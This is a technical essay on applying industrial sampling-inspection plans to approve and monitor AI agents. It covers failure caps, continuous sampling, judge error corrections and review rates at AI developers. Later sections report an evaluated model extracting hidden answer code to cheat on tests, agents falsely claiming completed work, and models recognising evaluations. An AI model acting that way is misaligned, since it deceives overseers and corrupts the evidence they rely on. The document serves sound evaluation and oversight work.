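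As with voting among agents, a second layer of protection helps most when failures are independent. Suppose that the agent attempts an unauthorised transfer on 0.1% of invoices and that the block fails once in 10,000 attempts. If these failures are independent, an unauthorised transfer gets through once in ten million invoices, or about once a decade for this bank. But both layers might read the agent's authority from the same table, and if a clerk entered the limit as $100,000 instead of $10,000, both would fail. Butler and Finelli showed why a test can't show whether the failures are independent. If joint failures are as rare as the bank hopes, it will not see any during the test in either case.

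Even so, a block makes the remaining sampling problem easier because it limits the size of each loss. If the agent makes a million payments a year and sends 0.05% of them to the wrong supplier, 500 payments go wrong. Capping every transfer at $10,000 limits their cost to $5 million a year, and a cap on each day's transfers would limit the damage from a sudden fault. The bank might then class a wrong payment as major instead of critical and accept a failure rate that it can test with hundreds or thousands of invoices instead of millions.

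The bank should still count the attempts that the block stops. They show how heavily the bank relies on the block, and they are easier to measure than breaches because they happen more often. An agent that attempts an unauthorised transfer on 0.5% of invoices would make about 15 attempts in 2,995 tests. The draft's floors for its two example agents forbid attempts as well as completed actions, so an agent can fail even if its controls work perfectly.

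### Expiry and requalification

A Profile is valid for a fixed period, one month in both of the draft's examples. Changes that would normally void it sooner include a new domain, a more consequential class of action, the removal of a critical control, and a change to the model or its surrounding software that could alter the tested behaviour. Hsu and colleagues say that other changes require only partial retesting or have no effect on the claim, but they leave open how to decide which changes need a full test.

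Manufacturers have similar rules. A car maker, for example, usually requires a supplier to submit a part for approval again after a change of material, tooling or factory. Engineers can often limit the new tests because they know which features the change affects. If a supplier replaces the drill that makes one hole, measuring that hole and the features around it may be enough. Engineers can also rely on continuity, since slight wear on a drill changes the hole only slightly.

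Neither assumption is safe for an agent. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that small changes in a digital system's input can produce large changes in its output, and that software fails on particular combinations of events rather than under a measurable stress. They noted that even in mechanical engineering, strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain onto another that was not designed for it. A new model version, or even one new sentence in the instructions, could affect how an agent treats any invoice.

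The bank can still limit the retesting by keeping its evidence about the agent separate from its evidence about the block.

| Change | Tests of the agent | Tests of the block |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Start again | Remain valid if the block runs outside the model |
| New tool that can send payments | Start again | Check that the block covers the new tool |
| Authority raised from $10,000 to $50,000 | Add tests around and between the two limits | Repeat at the new limit |
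| New payment system | Start again if the agent works with it differently | Start again |

This division makes the cap on transfers more valuable when a vendor updates its model often. Each update invalidates thousands of tests of the agent, but the cap stays in force while the bank repeats them.

If approval expires by date, repeated testing can also reject agents that are well within the limit. Suppose the bank ran a fresh zero-failure test of 2,995 invoices every month. An agent with a constant failure rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, would have a 74% chance of passing each test but less than a 3% chance of keeping its approval for a year. An agent with a failure rate of 0.001% would still have about a 30% chance of losing its approval in that time.

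If the agent's configuration and conditions haven't changed since the last test, the bank can combine the earlier results with the new ones. Two clean tests amount to 5,990 failure-free invoices, which rule out a failure rate of 0.05%. The monthly test could then be smaller and serve mainly to check that conditions are the same. A smaller test also makes it less likely that a good agent will lose its approval by chance.

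## Sampling a continuous stream of agent work

A company can check some of the agent's live work between approval tests. Support tickets arrive one at a time, so the company would have to choose how to divide them into batches, such as by week. Factories have the same problem with items on a conveyor belt. In 1943, Harold Dodge published a sampling plan for this case that doesn't use batches, now called CSP-1, for "continuous sampling plan".

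*A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), a Bell Laboratories paper, sets out the procedure. The inspector first checks every item. Once *i* items in a row have passed, the inspector checks only a random fraction *f* of the items that follow. If a sampled item fails, the inspector goes back to checking every item until another *i* in a row have passed. The inspector rejects or corrects any item that fails and lets unchecked items through.

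### How much the plan inspects and lets through

Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives Dodge's formulas, which assume that each item fails independently with the same probability *p*. Let *q* = 1 − *p*, and let *u*<sub>*j*</sub> be the average number of items the inspector must check to see *j* passes in a row. The inspector first needs *j* − 1 in a row and then one more item. With probability *p* that item fails and the count starts again, so

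$$u_j=u_{j-1}+1+p\,u_j\qquad\text{or}\qquad u_j=\frac{u_{j-1}+1}{q}$$

Starting from zero and repeating this *i* times gives the average length of full inspection:

$$u=\frac1q+\frac1{q^2}+\dots+\frac1{q^i}=\frac{1-q^i}{p\,q^i}$$

An item ends the sampling phase only if the inspector picks it and it fails, which has probability *fp*. Sampling therefore lasts *v* = 1/(*fp*) items on average. In a full cycle of *u* + *v* items, the inspector checks *u* + *fv*, so the average fraction inspected is

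$$F=\frac{u+fv}{u+v}=\frac{f}{f+(1-f)q^i}$$

If the inspector replaces every failure found with a good item, the average outgoing quality, used earlier for reviewed work, is *p*(1 − *F*).

With *i* = 50, *f* = 10% and a 2% failure rate, full inspection lasts 87 items on average and sampling lasts 500. The inspector checks all 87 and 50 of the 500, or 23.4% of the total. Of the items released, 1.53% are defective. The table gives the corresponding figures for other failure rates.

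| True failure rate | Full inspection lasts | Sampling lasts | Share inspected | Failures among released items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65 items | 1,000 items | 16% | 0.84% |
| 2% | 87 | 500 | 23% | 1.53% |
| 4% | 167 | 250 | 46% | 2.16% |
| 10% | 1,930 | 100 | 96% | 0.44% |

The last column peaks at about 2.16%, when the true failure rate is about 4.1%.

During sampling, each failure has a one-in-ten chance of being in the sample, so on average nine get through before the inspector catches one. This average is (1 − *f*)/*f* regardless of the failure rate, though a worse process releases the nine failures sooner. In an example in *MIL-STD-1916*, inspectors check spot welds with *i* = 116 and *f* = 1/48, so an average of 47 bad welds would get through in each sampling phase.

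### A stable week, then a model update

Suppose an agent answers 400 support tickets a day, five days a week, and fails 2% of them. Reviewers use CSP-1 with *i* = 50 and *f* = 10%. They read each answer they inspect before it goes to the customer, and correct it if it is wrong.

On Monday, reviewers read every ticket until they see 50 passes in a row, which on average happens before they finish a quarter of the day's tickets. They then read 40 tickets a day until they find a failure, typically on Tuesday, and go back to reading everything. In an average week, the agent makes 40 errors. Reviewers read about 470 of the 2,000 tickets and correct nine of the errors, and the other 31 reach customers. Reviewers return to full review three or four times a week even though the agent has not changed.

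The vendor then updates the model, and the failure rate doubles to 4%. If reviewers are sampling at the time, they find their first failure after 250 tickets on average, or about five working hours. Half the time they find it within 173 tickets, but one time in twenty it takes about 750, nearly two days.

This first failure sends them back to full review, but every failure before the update did the same, so they have no reason yet to suspect a change. Hryniewicz argues that continuous plans should include an automatic alarm for a process that gets worse. The company could, for example, investigate whenever reviewers have read 190 tickets in one phase of full review without seeing 50 passes in a row. This would happen in about 5% of phases at the old failure rate, or roughly once every six weeks, and in 31% of phases at the doubled rate. On average, the alarm would come about 1,200 tickets,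 or about three working days, after the update. By then, about 29 wrong answers would have reached customers.

Even without an alarm, CSP-1 limits the damage by increasing review. The agent now makes 80 errors a week instead of 40, but the number that reach customers rises only from 31 to 43, because reviewers read about 920 tickets instead of 470. They may not have the time. If a ticket takes three minutes to review, sampling takes two hours a day and full review takes 20. *MIL-STD-1916* allows continuous sampling only where there is enough space, equipment and staff to inspect everything when required. It also lets the government stop accepting the product if full inspection lasts too long, until the producer removes the cause.

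A company that knows about the update can react sooner. Under *MIL-STD-1916*, inspectors may sample only while all units have the same configuration and come from stable conditions, and they must return to full inspection when either condition fails. The reviewers would therefore read every ticket from the moment of the update. But an agent with a 4% failure rate needs only 167 tickets on average to get 50 passes in a row and return to sampling, and 13% of the time its first 50 tickets all pass. Such a run is much weaker evidence than a new approval test.

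Dodge and a colleague, Torrey, later changed the plan to reduce the constant switching. In their version, CSP-2, a failure in the sample leads to full inspection only if the inspector finds another within the next *k* sampled items, where *k* usually equals *i*. For the support agent at its original 2% error rate, this cuts the share of tickets reviewed from 23% to 16% and raises the share released with errors slightly, from 1.5% to 1.7%. But at a 4% error rate, sampling lasts 537 tickets instead of 250, and 2.7% of tickets are released with errors instead of 2.2%.

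### Unstable and clustered failures

The CSP-1 figures assume that the failure rate is constant, failures are independent, verdicts are immediate, and reviewers correct an answer before it is sent. In *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, Derman, Johns and Lieberman (1959) define the first two conditions together as statistical control, and a support agent can easily violate both.

The plan can work better when failures are clustered. Suppose the agent still fails 2% of its tickets, but a tool it uses keeps going down, so the failures come in runs of ten consecutive tickets, once every 500 tickets. Sampling misses the whole run 35% of the time. When it catches a failure, reviewers read every ticket that follows and correct the rest of the run. On average, about six of the ten failures go uncorrected, which is 1.2% of all tickets, compared with 1.5% when failures are independent.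 Reviewers also read fewer tickets, about 16% of the total.

The worst pattern is one in which the failure rate depends on the phase of inspection. Suppose every ticket is right during full review and wrong during sampling. Reviewers read 50 good tickets, then let nine bad ones through on average before they catch the tenth, and the cycle starts again. Nine tickets in 60, or 15%, go out wrong. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that CSP-1 guarantees a limit even without statistical control, though a different one from Dodge's. Hryniewicz gives the formula:

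$$\frac{1/f-1}{1/f+i}=\frac{10-1}{10+50}=15\%$$

This is seven times the 2.16% limit that holds for a constant failure rate. Critics of the 15% figure say that only an all-knowing demon could produce such a pattern. But a mild version could arise by accident if reviewers usually finish full review on easy morning tickets and the difficult ones arrive in the afternoon.

### A limit that needs no stable process

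Abraham Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz published a plan in 1945 that keeps the failure rate after inspection within a set limit, however the incoming failure rate changes. Girshick (1948) explains the simplest form in *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production*. Inspectors divide the stream into lots of *g* groups of *k* items each and check one random item per group. If they find *m* failures before the lot ends, they check everything in the remaining groups. They start the count again with each new lot.

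The proof needs only a few steps. If a group contains *d* failures, the chance that the sampled item is one of them is *d*/*k*. On average, then, the inspector removes *d*/*k* failures and leaves *d*(*k* − 1)/*k*, which is *k* − 1 times as many. This holds for every group, so the failures left behind in the sampled groups average *k* − 1 times the number found there. The inspector stops sampling at *m* failures, so on average no more than (*k* − 1)*m* remain in a lot of *kg* items:

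$$\text{average outgoing failure rate}\le\frac{k-1}{k}\times\frac{m}{g}$$

For the support agent, a week of 2,000 tickets could be split into 200 groups of ten, with full review after the fifth failure. The limit is 0.9 × 5/200, or 2.25%. At a constant 2% failure rate, reviewers would read 19% of tickets and release 1.6% with errors, which is close to CSP-1's results. To guarantee the same 2.25% without assuming a constant failure rate, CSP-1 would require 390 passes in a row before sampling, and reviewers would read 99.7% of the tickets.

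The drawback is that the plan reacts more slowly than CSP-1 and can let long stretches of bad work through. Suppose the agent makes no mistakes from Monday to Thursday and then fails a quarter of Friday's tickets. Sampling catches the fifth failure after about 200 tickets, when 45 wrong answers have already gone out. Those 45 are only 2.25% of the week's tickets, so the plan has stayed within its average limit, but 22.5% of the first 200 customers on Friday got a wrong answer. CSP-1 would have returned to full review after about 40 tickets and nine wrong answers. Girshick concedes this weakness, describing a demon that can't break the average limit but can arrange the failures so that quality is "highly variable and spotty".

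The Wald–Wolfowitz plan also performs worse than CSP-1 at high failure rates. At a 10% failure rate, it releases 2.25% of tickets with errors, while CSP-1 releases 0.44% because it keeps reviewers on full review nearly all the time.

By 1948 the US Census Bureau was using a version of the plan without fixed lots to control errors in coding and punching cards. Classifying census answers is much closer to an agent's work than spot welding is. ASTM's current *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* also covers "data or records", but its plans, including CSP-1, require a process capable of stable quality. It preserves a military standard last issued as *MIL-STD-1235C* (1988), which the government has cancelled.

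### Late verdicts and actions that cannot be undone

A gauge shows immediately whether a part is defective, but reviews of an agent's tickets can lag. If reviewers of sampled tickets are two working days behind, another 800 tickets go out under sampling before anyone knows about a failure. At a 2% failure rate, those tickets contain about 14 unreviewed errors, which raises the average number of errors that get through in a sampling phase from nine to 23. At a 4% failure rate, the average rises to 38.

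Some failures aren't visible when the reviewer reads the ticket. For example, the agent may tell a customer that a charge will disappear from the next bill, and nobody finds out that this was wrong until the bill arrives four weeks later. Suppose 2% of tickets fail and half of those failures are hidden in this way. CSP-1 responds only to the visible 1%, of which 0.84 percentage points get through, and all of the hidden 1% gets through. About 1.8% of tickets then go out wrong, compared with 1.5% if every failure were visible. The 2.16% limit also no longer applies, because a rise in hidden failures never triggers full review.

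If an update makes the agent fail 1% of tickets in this hidden way, about 80 customers will have wrong answers before the first bill arrives. An approval that expires after a month could come up for renewal before anyone has seen one of these failures. To measure them, the company could take a random sample of tickets closed four weeks earlier and check what happened to each customer. That would show how common the failures are and which version of the agent caused them, but too late to prevent them.

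CSP-1's formulas also assume that defects found in inspection are corrected before release. If reviewers read tickets only after the answers have gone out, all of the bad answers, 2% of the total, reach customers, and review can at most shorten the time that some customers act on bad advice. For critical defects, MIL-STD-1916 requires inspectors to check everything produced since the last inspected unit that passed. With a 10% sample, that is about nine tickets on average, which at a 2% failure rate contain about 0.2 failures. But a 10% sample misses about nine failures for each one it finds, and most of those are further back, so a support team that finds a dangerous answer would have to search the whole sampling phase.

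Going back over earlier work doesn't help if the agent has deleted an account or sent money to a stranger. A separate ASTM guide to plans based on MIL-STD-1916 excludes destructive tests and products that can't feasibly be screened. An irreversible action that takes effect at once falls under the second exclusion. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that costly or irreversible actions require supervision while the agent is working, because reviewing outputs alone can't reliably catch the errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an agent asks for approval but keeps working while it waits, a rejection may arrive after later steps have taken effect.

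The formula (1 − *f*)/*f* shows why sampling is a poor fit for such actions. Even if a person checked half of them before they took effect, an average of one bad action would get through before the check caught one. Where even one bad action would be unacceptable, the company needs approval for every action or a software block like the one on the bank's transfers.

### How much live agent work gets checked

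Published accounts of live monitoring mostly describe fixed sampling rates or a search for suspicious cases. *online evals*, course material for developers, includes code that automatically scores a random 10% of an agent's runs. A second version scores every run that ends in an error and between 5% and 20% of the others, depending on the type of request. These rates are teaching examples and don't come from a real deployment.

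Reviewing a fixed 10% of tickets is the same as CSP-1's sampling phase without the return to full inspection after a failure. Even if a person corrected every sampled failure before release, a 2% failure rate would leave 1.8% of tickets wrong, and a 4% rate would leave 3.6% wrong. CSP-1 reduces these figures to 1.5% and 2.2% by returning to full inspection.

A flat sampling rate also often misses small customers. tianpan.co's *Trace Sampling for Agents* (2026) describes services where a few large customers generate millions of sessions a day and hundreds of small ones generate dozens each. With a 1% sample, a customer with 30 sessions in a day has a 74% chance of not appearing in that day's sample.

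tianpan.co's *Sampling Bias in Agent Traces* (2026) describes an alternative, which is to store the records of all unusually expensive or low-scoring runs, plus 1% to 5% of those that look healthy. A person may read far fewer than are stored. This helps find faults, but the share of bad runs among the stored records is much higher than the failure rate across all runs. Suppose that 200 of 2,000 tickets look suspicious and 60 of those 200 are wrong, while a 2% sample of the other 1,800 contains one error in 36 tickets. The raw failure rate is 61 in 236, or 26%. Each ticket in the healthy sample represents 50, so the weighted estimate is 110 errors in 2,000, or 5.5%. Nearly half of that estimate comes from the one error in the healthy sample. *CARE* (2026) describes an inspection system for customer-service agents that keeps separate queues and denominators for different kinds of inspection,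 so that nobody mistakes the failure rate in a selected sample for the rate in all traffic.

In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 74% of survey respondents had people check outputs and 52% used a language model as a judge. Two of the teams interviewed sent low-confidence answers to experts and checked a random share of the high-confidence ones. The random checks can catch errors in answers the judge rated with high confidence, which READY's fixed threshold would miss.

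People at the largest AI developers see only a tiny share of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) infers from OpenAI's voluntary reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of the company's internal coding-agent runs were sent for review. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two per thousand. People read about 50 of the flagged transcripts each week, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

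The monitors pick out the suspicious transcripts before people review those 50. If the 50 were a random sample instead, about a million failures would get through for each one a person saw. Good monitors could make the review far more effective than that, but reading flagged transcripts can't show how many failures the monitors miss. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people also review a sample of unflagged cases. If they read 299 random ones and found no failures, they could rule out a failure rate of 1% or higher among the unflagged transcripts with 95% confidence. The flag rate implies at least 50 million transcripts a week, so a failure rate just under 1% would still mean almost half a million unflagged failures.

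## Faulty tests and agents that exploit them

Any judge of an agent's work, human or automatic, can pass bad work or fail good work. Both mistakes change the agent's chance of approval under the plan that samples 125 tasks and allows three failures.

### The apparent failure rate

Let *p* be the agent's true failure rate, *m* the share of failures that the judge misses, and *w* the share of good work that it wrongly fails. A share *p* of the tasks are failures, and the judge catches 1 − *m* of them. The other 1 − *p* are good, and the judge fails a share *w* of those. The failure rate that the judge reports is therefore

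$$p_{\text{app}}=p(1-m)+(1-p)w$$

Suppose the agent fails 1% of its tasks, and the judge misses 20% of failures and wrongly fails 2% of good work. The apparent failure rate is then 0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02, or 2.78%, and the agent's chance of approval falls from 96% to 54%. About seven in ten of the reported failures are good work, because there are 99 good tasks for every bad one. The table shows the effect of the same judge at other failure rates.

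| True failure rate | Apparent failure rate | Approval with a perfect judge | Approval with this judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00% | 100% | 76% |
| 1% | 2.78% | 96% | 54% |
| 3% | 4.34% | 48% | 20% |
| 5% | 5.90% | 12% | 6% |

Even an agent that never fails would be rejected about a quarter of the time. The judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out when the agent's true failure rate *p* equals *w*/(*w* + *m*), which is 9.1% for this judge. Agents that fail more often than that look better than they are.

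If the company knows *m* and *w*, it can allow for them in the plan. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same relation to convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate the judge reports. An AQL of 1% becomes 2.78%, and a limiting quality of 5% becomes 5.9%. The converted rates are harder to tell apart, so the plan needs more tasks. For a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 10%, a plan with a perfect judge needs 132 tasks and allows three failures. With this judge, it needs 358 tasks and allows 15 reported failures.

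A remedy that takes less work is to have a person recheck every failure the judge reports, about three or four in an average sample of 125 from this agent. If the person is always right, the agent with a 1% failure rate passes 98% of the time. But rechecking doesn't find the failures the judge misses, so an agent that fails 5% of its tasks appears to fail 4% and passes 26% of the time instead of 12%.

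### Test tasks that are themselves broken

The calculation above treats the judge's mistakes as random, but a badly written test task causes the same mistake every time. In SWE-bench Pro, a widely used coding benchmark, a model must change a real software project and then pass tests it can't see. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's public tasks are broken.

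OpenAI's automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final judgment, finding 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Five software engineers separately reviewed each flagged task and identified 249 as broken (34.1% of the benchmark). Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so they reject code that works. Some instructions leave out a requirement or point to the wrong behaviour. Other tests check too little of the requested feature and pass incomplete work. The engineers considered this last fault the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. A team that looks for broken tasks only among its agent's failures will rarely find these tests, because the agent usually passes them.

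If four of the 125 tasks in a suite reject every correct solution, the plan that allows three failures will reject even a perfect agent. Repeating the tasks doesn't help, so the team has to repair or remove the faulty ones, preferably before it sees the agent's results, because afterwards it has a motive to find fault only with the tasks its agent failed.

Models can pass broken tasks. The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By the engineers' count, only about 75% of the tasks were sound or too lenient, so these models must have passed some tasks whose main fault was a strict test or poor instructions. They may have guessed the missing details or already had the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark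 after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI has now withdrawn its earlier recommendation of SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for another flawed benchmark.

### How often model judges are wrong

Many agent tasks have no automatic test, so companies often use a language model as the judge. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, measured such judges on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. A model that judged each run in a single call accepted 27.9% of the failed runs and rejected 25% of the successful ones. Their system, VeriCUA, can also inspect files and stored data. It accepted only 13.9% of failed runs but rejected 28.7% of successful ones, partly because they counted a run as rejected whenever VeriCUA gave no verdict.

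Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted faults in the work of a simulated refund desk so that the correct verdicts were known. A small model that read only the customer's request and the agent's final reply wrongly failed 33% of clean runs. When the same model could read every step and was told to check each one, it wrongly failed none of 100 clean runs. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) describes an older experiment in which GPT-4 judged plans for rearranging blocks, accepting 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejecting only one of 55 valid ones.

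The last two columns of the table apply the formula for the apparent failure rate to these results.

| Judge | Failures missed | Good work wrongly failed | Apparent rate if the true rate is 1% | If it is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, desktop tasks | 27.9% | 25.0% | 25.5% | 29.7% |
| VeriCUA, desktop tasks | 13.9% | 28.7% | 29.3% | 34.4% |
| Final reply only, refunds | 38.7% | 33.0% | 33.3% | 35.8% |
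| Every step, refunds | 14.3% | 0% | 0.9% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4, block plans | 84.4% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 3.2% |

With the single-call judge, agents that fail 1% and 5% of their tasks appear to fail 25.5% and 27.4%. Telling them apart at the customary risks would take about 4,700 tasks, compared with 132 for a perfect judge, even if the company knew the judge's error rates exactly. GPT-4 is too lenient instead, so an agent that fails 10% of its tasks would have a 43% chance of passing the 125-task plan.

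The judge that checked every refund step looks far better, but a clean result on 100 runs is still consistent with a wrongful failure rate of up to 3.6%. At that rate, the 125-task plan would approve an agent with a 1% failure rate only about one time in five. The judge therefore needs to be tested on more runs before anyone relies on it to approve such an agent.

A judge cannot detect some faults from the agent's final reply alone. In four of Mohammadi's six kinds of fault, the reply was the same as in the clean run, for example when the agent issued a refund without checking whether the customer was eligible. The judge that read only the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching clean runs just as often, so it was not detecting the faults. A company that tests its judge only on known failures would not discover this problem.

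Judges can also take an agent's word for what it has done. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service runs in which the agent claimed to have completed a task but hadn't. Given one of these runs and one real success, the best judge found the false one more suspicious about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence of success. A simple classifier trained on the words in earlier runs reached 83%.

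Judges can be built to pass fewer failed tasks. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, found that two earlier judges passed at least 45% and at least 22% of failed web tasks. Their own judge, which looks for the most relevant screenshots for each requirement, passed between 1% and 8%.

A judge that notices failures doesn't help if nothing acts on its findings. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined their company's food-ordering agent. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic gate reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The model judge had often described such problems in its notes, but it had no suitable category for them and usually filed them under "brand voice". The gate didn't use the judge's scores in any case. It responded only to crashes, missing replies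 and a few fixed checks.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

Solving the formula for the apparent failure rate for *p* gives an estimate of the true rate:

$$\hat p=\frac{p_{\text{app}}-w}{1-m-w}$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for model judges. For the judge in the first example, an apparent rate of 2.78% gives a corrected rate of (2.78% − 2%)/0.78, or 1%.

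The estimate is very sensitive to *w* when failures are rare. If the judge actually fails 3% of good work but the company believes it fails 2%, the same agent has an apparent failure rate of 3.77% and an estimated true rate of 2.3%. The correction also has no information to use when a gate reports no failures, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

People estimate *m* and *w* by labeling some tasks, and these estimates have errors. Suppose that people label 500 tasks, including 25 failures, and again find error rates of 20% and 2%. The judge alone then labels another 10,000 tasks. To conclude with 95% confidence that the agent's true failure rate is below 5%, the method of Feng and colleagues requires a reported rate below 4.6%, which corresponds to a true rate of 3.4%. If the company knew the judge's error rates exactly, a reported rate of 5.5%, which corresponds to a true rate of 4.5%, would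 be low enough.

By the same approximation, a company that used only the 500 human verdicts could approve an agent with an observed failure rate of up to 3.4%, so the 10,000 extra verdicts bring no advantage in this example. Feng and colleagues prove that a judge can make the test more powerful, but only if the judge's error rates are low enough.

These methods also assume that the judge's error rates are the same for the new agent as for the labelled tasks. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where a judge could tell right from wrong answers to biology questions moderately well for one model but hardly at all for another. Applying the same correction to both models on these questions made the less accurate one appear more accurate, with high confidence.

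The length of an agent's run can have a similar effect. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an analysis in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest third of runs, but 18% to 48% among the longest. An agent that takes more steps could therefore look worse even if it succeeds just as often. The paper's own partly simulated comparison of four agents found that applying the same correction to all of them gave success rates that were wrong by up to 24.5 percentage points.

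Ameur and colleagues recommend having people check a random sample of each agent's own tasks. Let *f*<sub>i</sub> be a forecast of whether task *i* failed, based on the judge's verdict, and let *F*<sub>i</sub> equal 1 if it really failed and 0 if it didn't. *R*<sub>i</sub> equals 1 if a person checks the task and 0 otherwise, and φ<sub>i</sub> is the probability of a check. The estimated failure rate is

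$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f_i+\frac{R_i}{\varphi_i}(F_i-f_i)\right]$$

If people check one task in ten, each error they find counts ten times, to represent similar errors in the unchecked tasks. On average, this removes the judge's bias even if the forecasts are poor, provided that the people are right and every task has a known chance of being checked. The method in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) similarly requires that every true failure have some chance of being checked.

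How the company chooses which tasks to check greatly affects how precisely it can estimate the agent's failure rate. Suppose that an agent fails 1% of 1,000 tasks, the judge again has error rates of 20% and 2%, and people can check 100 tasks. If they check 100 at random and ignore the judge, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 1.0 percentage points. Using the judge's raw verdicts as forecasts raises it to 1.4, because this judge is wrong on 2.2% of tasks, more often than the agent fails. If people check all of the roughly 28 tasks that the judge failed and a random 72 of those it passed, the standard error falls to 0.6.

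### When an agent cheats on the test

An agent can also exploit a fault in the test instead of doing the work. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered this in June 2026 when it tried to measure the *task horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% task horizon is how long a person would take to do a task that the model can complete half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this is different from how long the model can run without stopping.

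METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. The model's estimated task horizon depended heavily on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

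| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting those attempts as successes gave a result far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more. METR's standard method gives the lowest figure, but that figure depends on how much cheating METR detected. METR also believes the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

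The same choice can decide whether a company approves an agent. Suppose an agent completes 118 of 125 tasks properly, fails two, and exploits a fault in the test on the other five. If exploits count as failures, the agent has seven failures and the plan rejects it. If they count as successes, it has two and passes. Discarding them leaves two failures in 120 tasks, but this makes the agent look better than it is if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do, because it would have failed those tasks.

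An exploit should count as a failure in approval testing because the agent didn't do the work it was given. The company needs to write this into its definition of failure before the test. It could also treat some exploits as critical failures and allow none, as the bank did with unauthorised transfers. An exploit the judge doesn't notice is recorded as a pass, which adds to the share of failures missed.

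Counting cheating as failure is cautious when a company wants to know whether an agent is good enough. But it makes a capable model that cheats look weaker than it is, so it may not be cautious when an evaluator is checking whether a model is capable enough to be dangerous. METR judged from other evidence, including benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

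### Why a larger test may not help

A larger sample would not fix the problem in the earlier example, where an agent fails 1% of its tasks in testing and 5% in service. It would only make the estimate of the test failure rate more precise. Increasing the sample from 125 tasks to 12,500 reduces the standard error from 0.9 percentage points to 0.09, but the estimate is still about four points below the failure rate in service. If the agent fails 125 of the 12,500 tasks, the 95% upper confidence bound is about 1.2%, and the company would wrongly be very confident that the agent will fail far fewer than 5% of its tasks in service.

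An agent can perform differently in service than in testing for ordinary reasons, such as unrepresentative tasks or test data that are cleaner than real data. It can also do so because it responds to the test itself. There is evidence that some models recognise when they are being evaluated, and METR reports substantial situational awareness in GPT-5.6 Sol.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a manufacturing precedent for agents that exploit tests. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency disclosed that the company had installed software to recognise the official laboratory emissions test. The cars' emission controls worked fully during the test but not in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and regulators could have tested all of them in the laboratory without finding the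 problem.

Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy by testing three diesel cars on the road with portable measuring equipment in 2013. One Volkswagen emitted nitrogen oxides at 15 to 35 times the limit and another at 5 to 20 times the limit, although both had met the standard in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, generally stayed at or below the limit on the road.

Three cars would be far too few for a sampling plan, but the difference was so large that it could hardly be due to chance. The road tests gave the researchers a second measurement of the same cars in ordinary use. The tests couldn't show what caused the difference, and Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted using the software. Road results also vary with traffic, hills and weather, so they supplement laboratory tests but don't replace them. The European Union began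 requiring both kinds of test for new car models in 2017, with a road limit for nitrogen oxides that was initially 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

A company can make a similar comparison by scoring a random sample of an agent's live tasks by the same rules as its test. If the scoring is accurate, the plan that samples 132 tasks and allows three failures would pass an agent that fails 5% of its live tasks only 10% of the time, however well the agent did before launch. The sample should come from ordinary work, with nothing to mark it as a test. A bad agent would be doing real work during this check, so the company should start with tasks whose results it can hold back or reverse.
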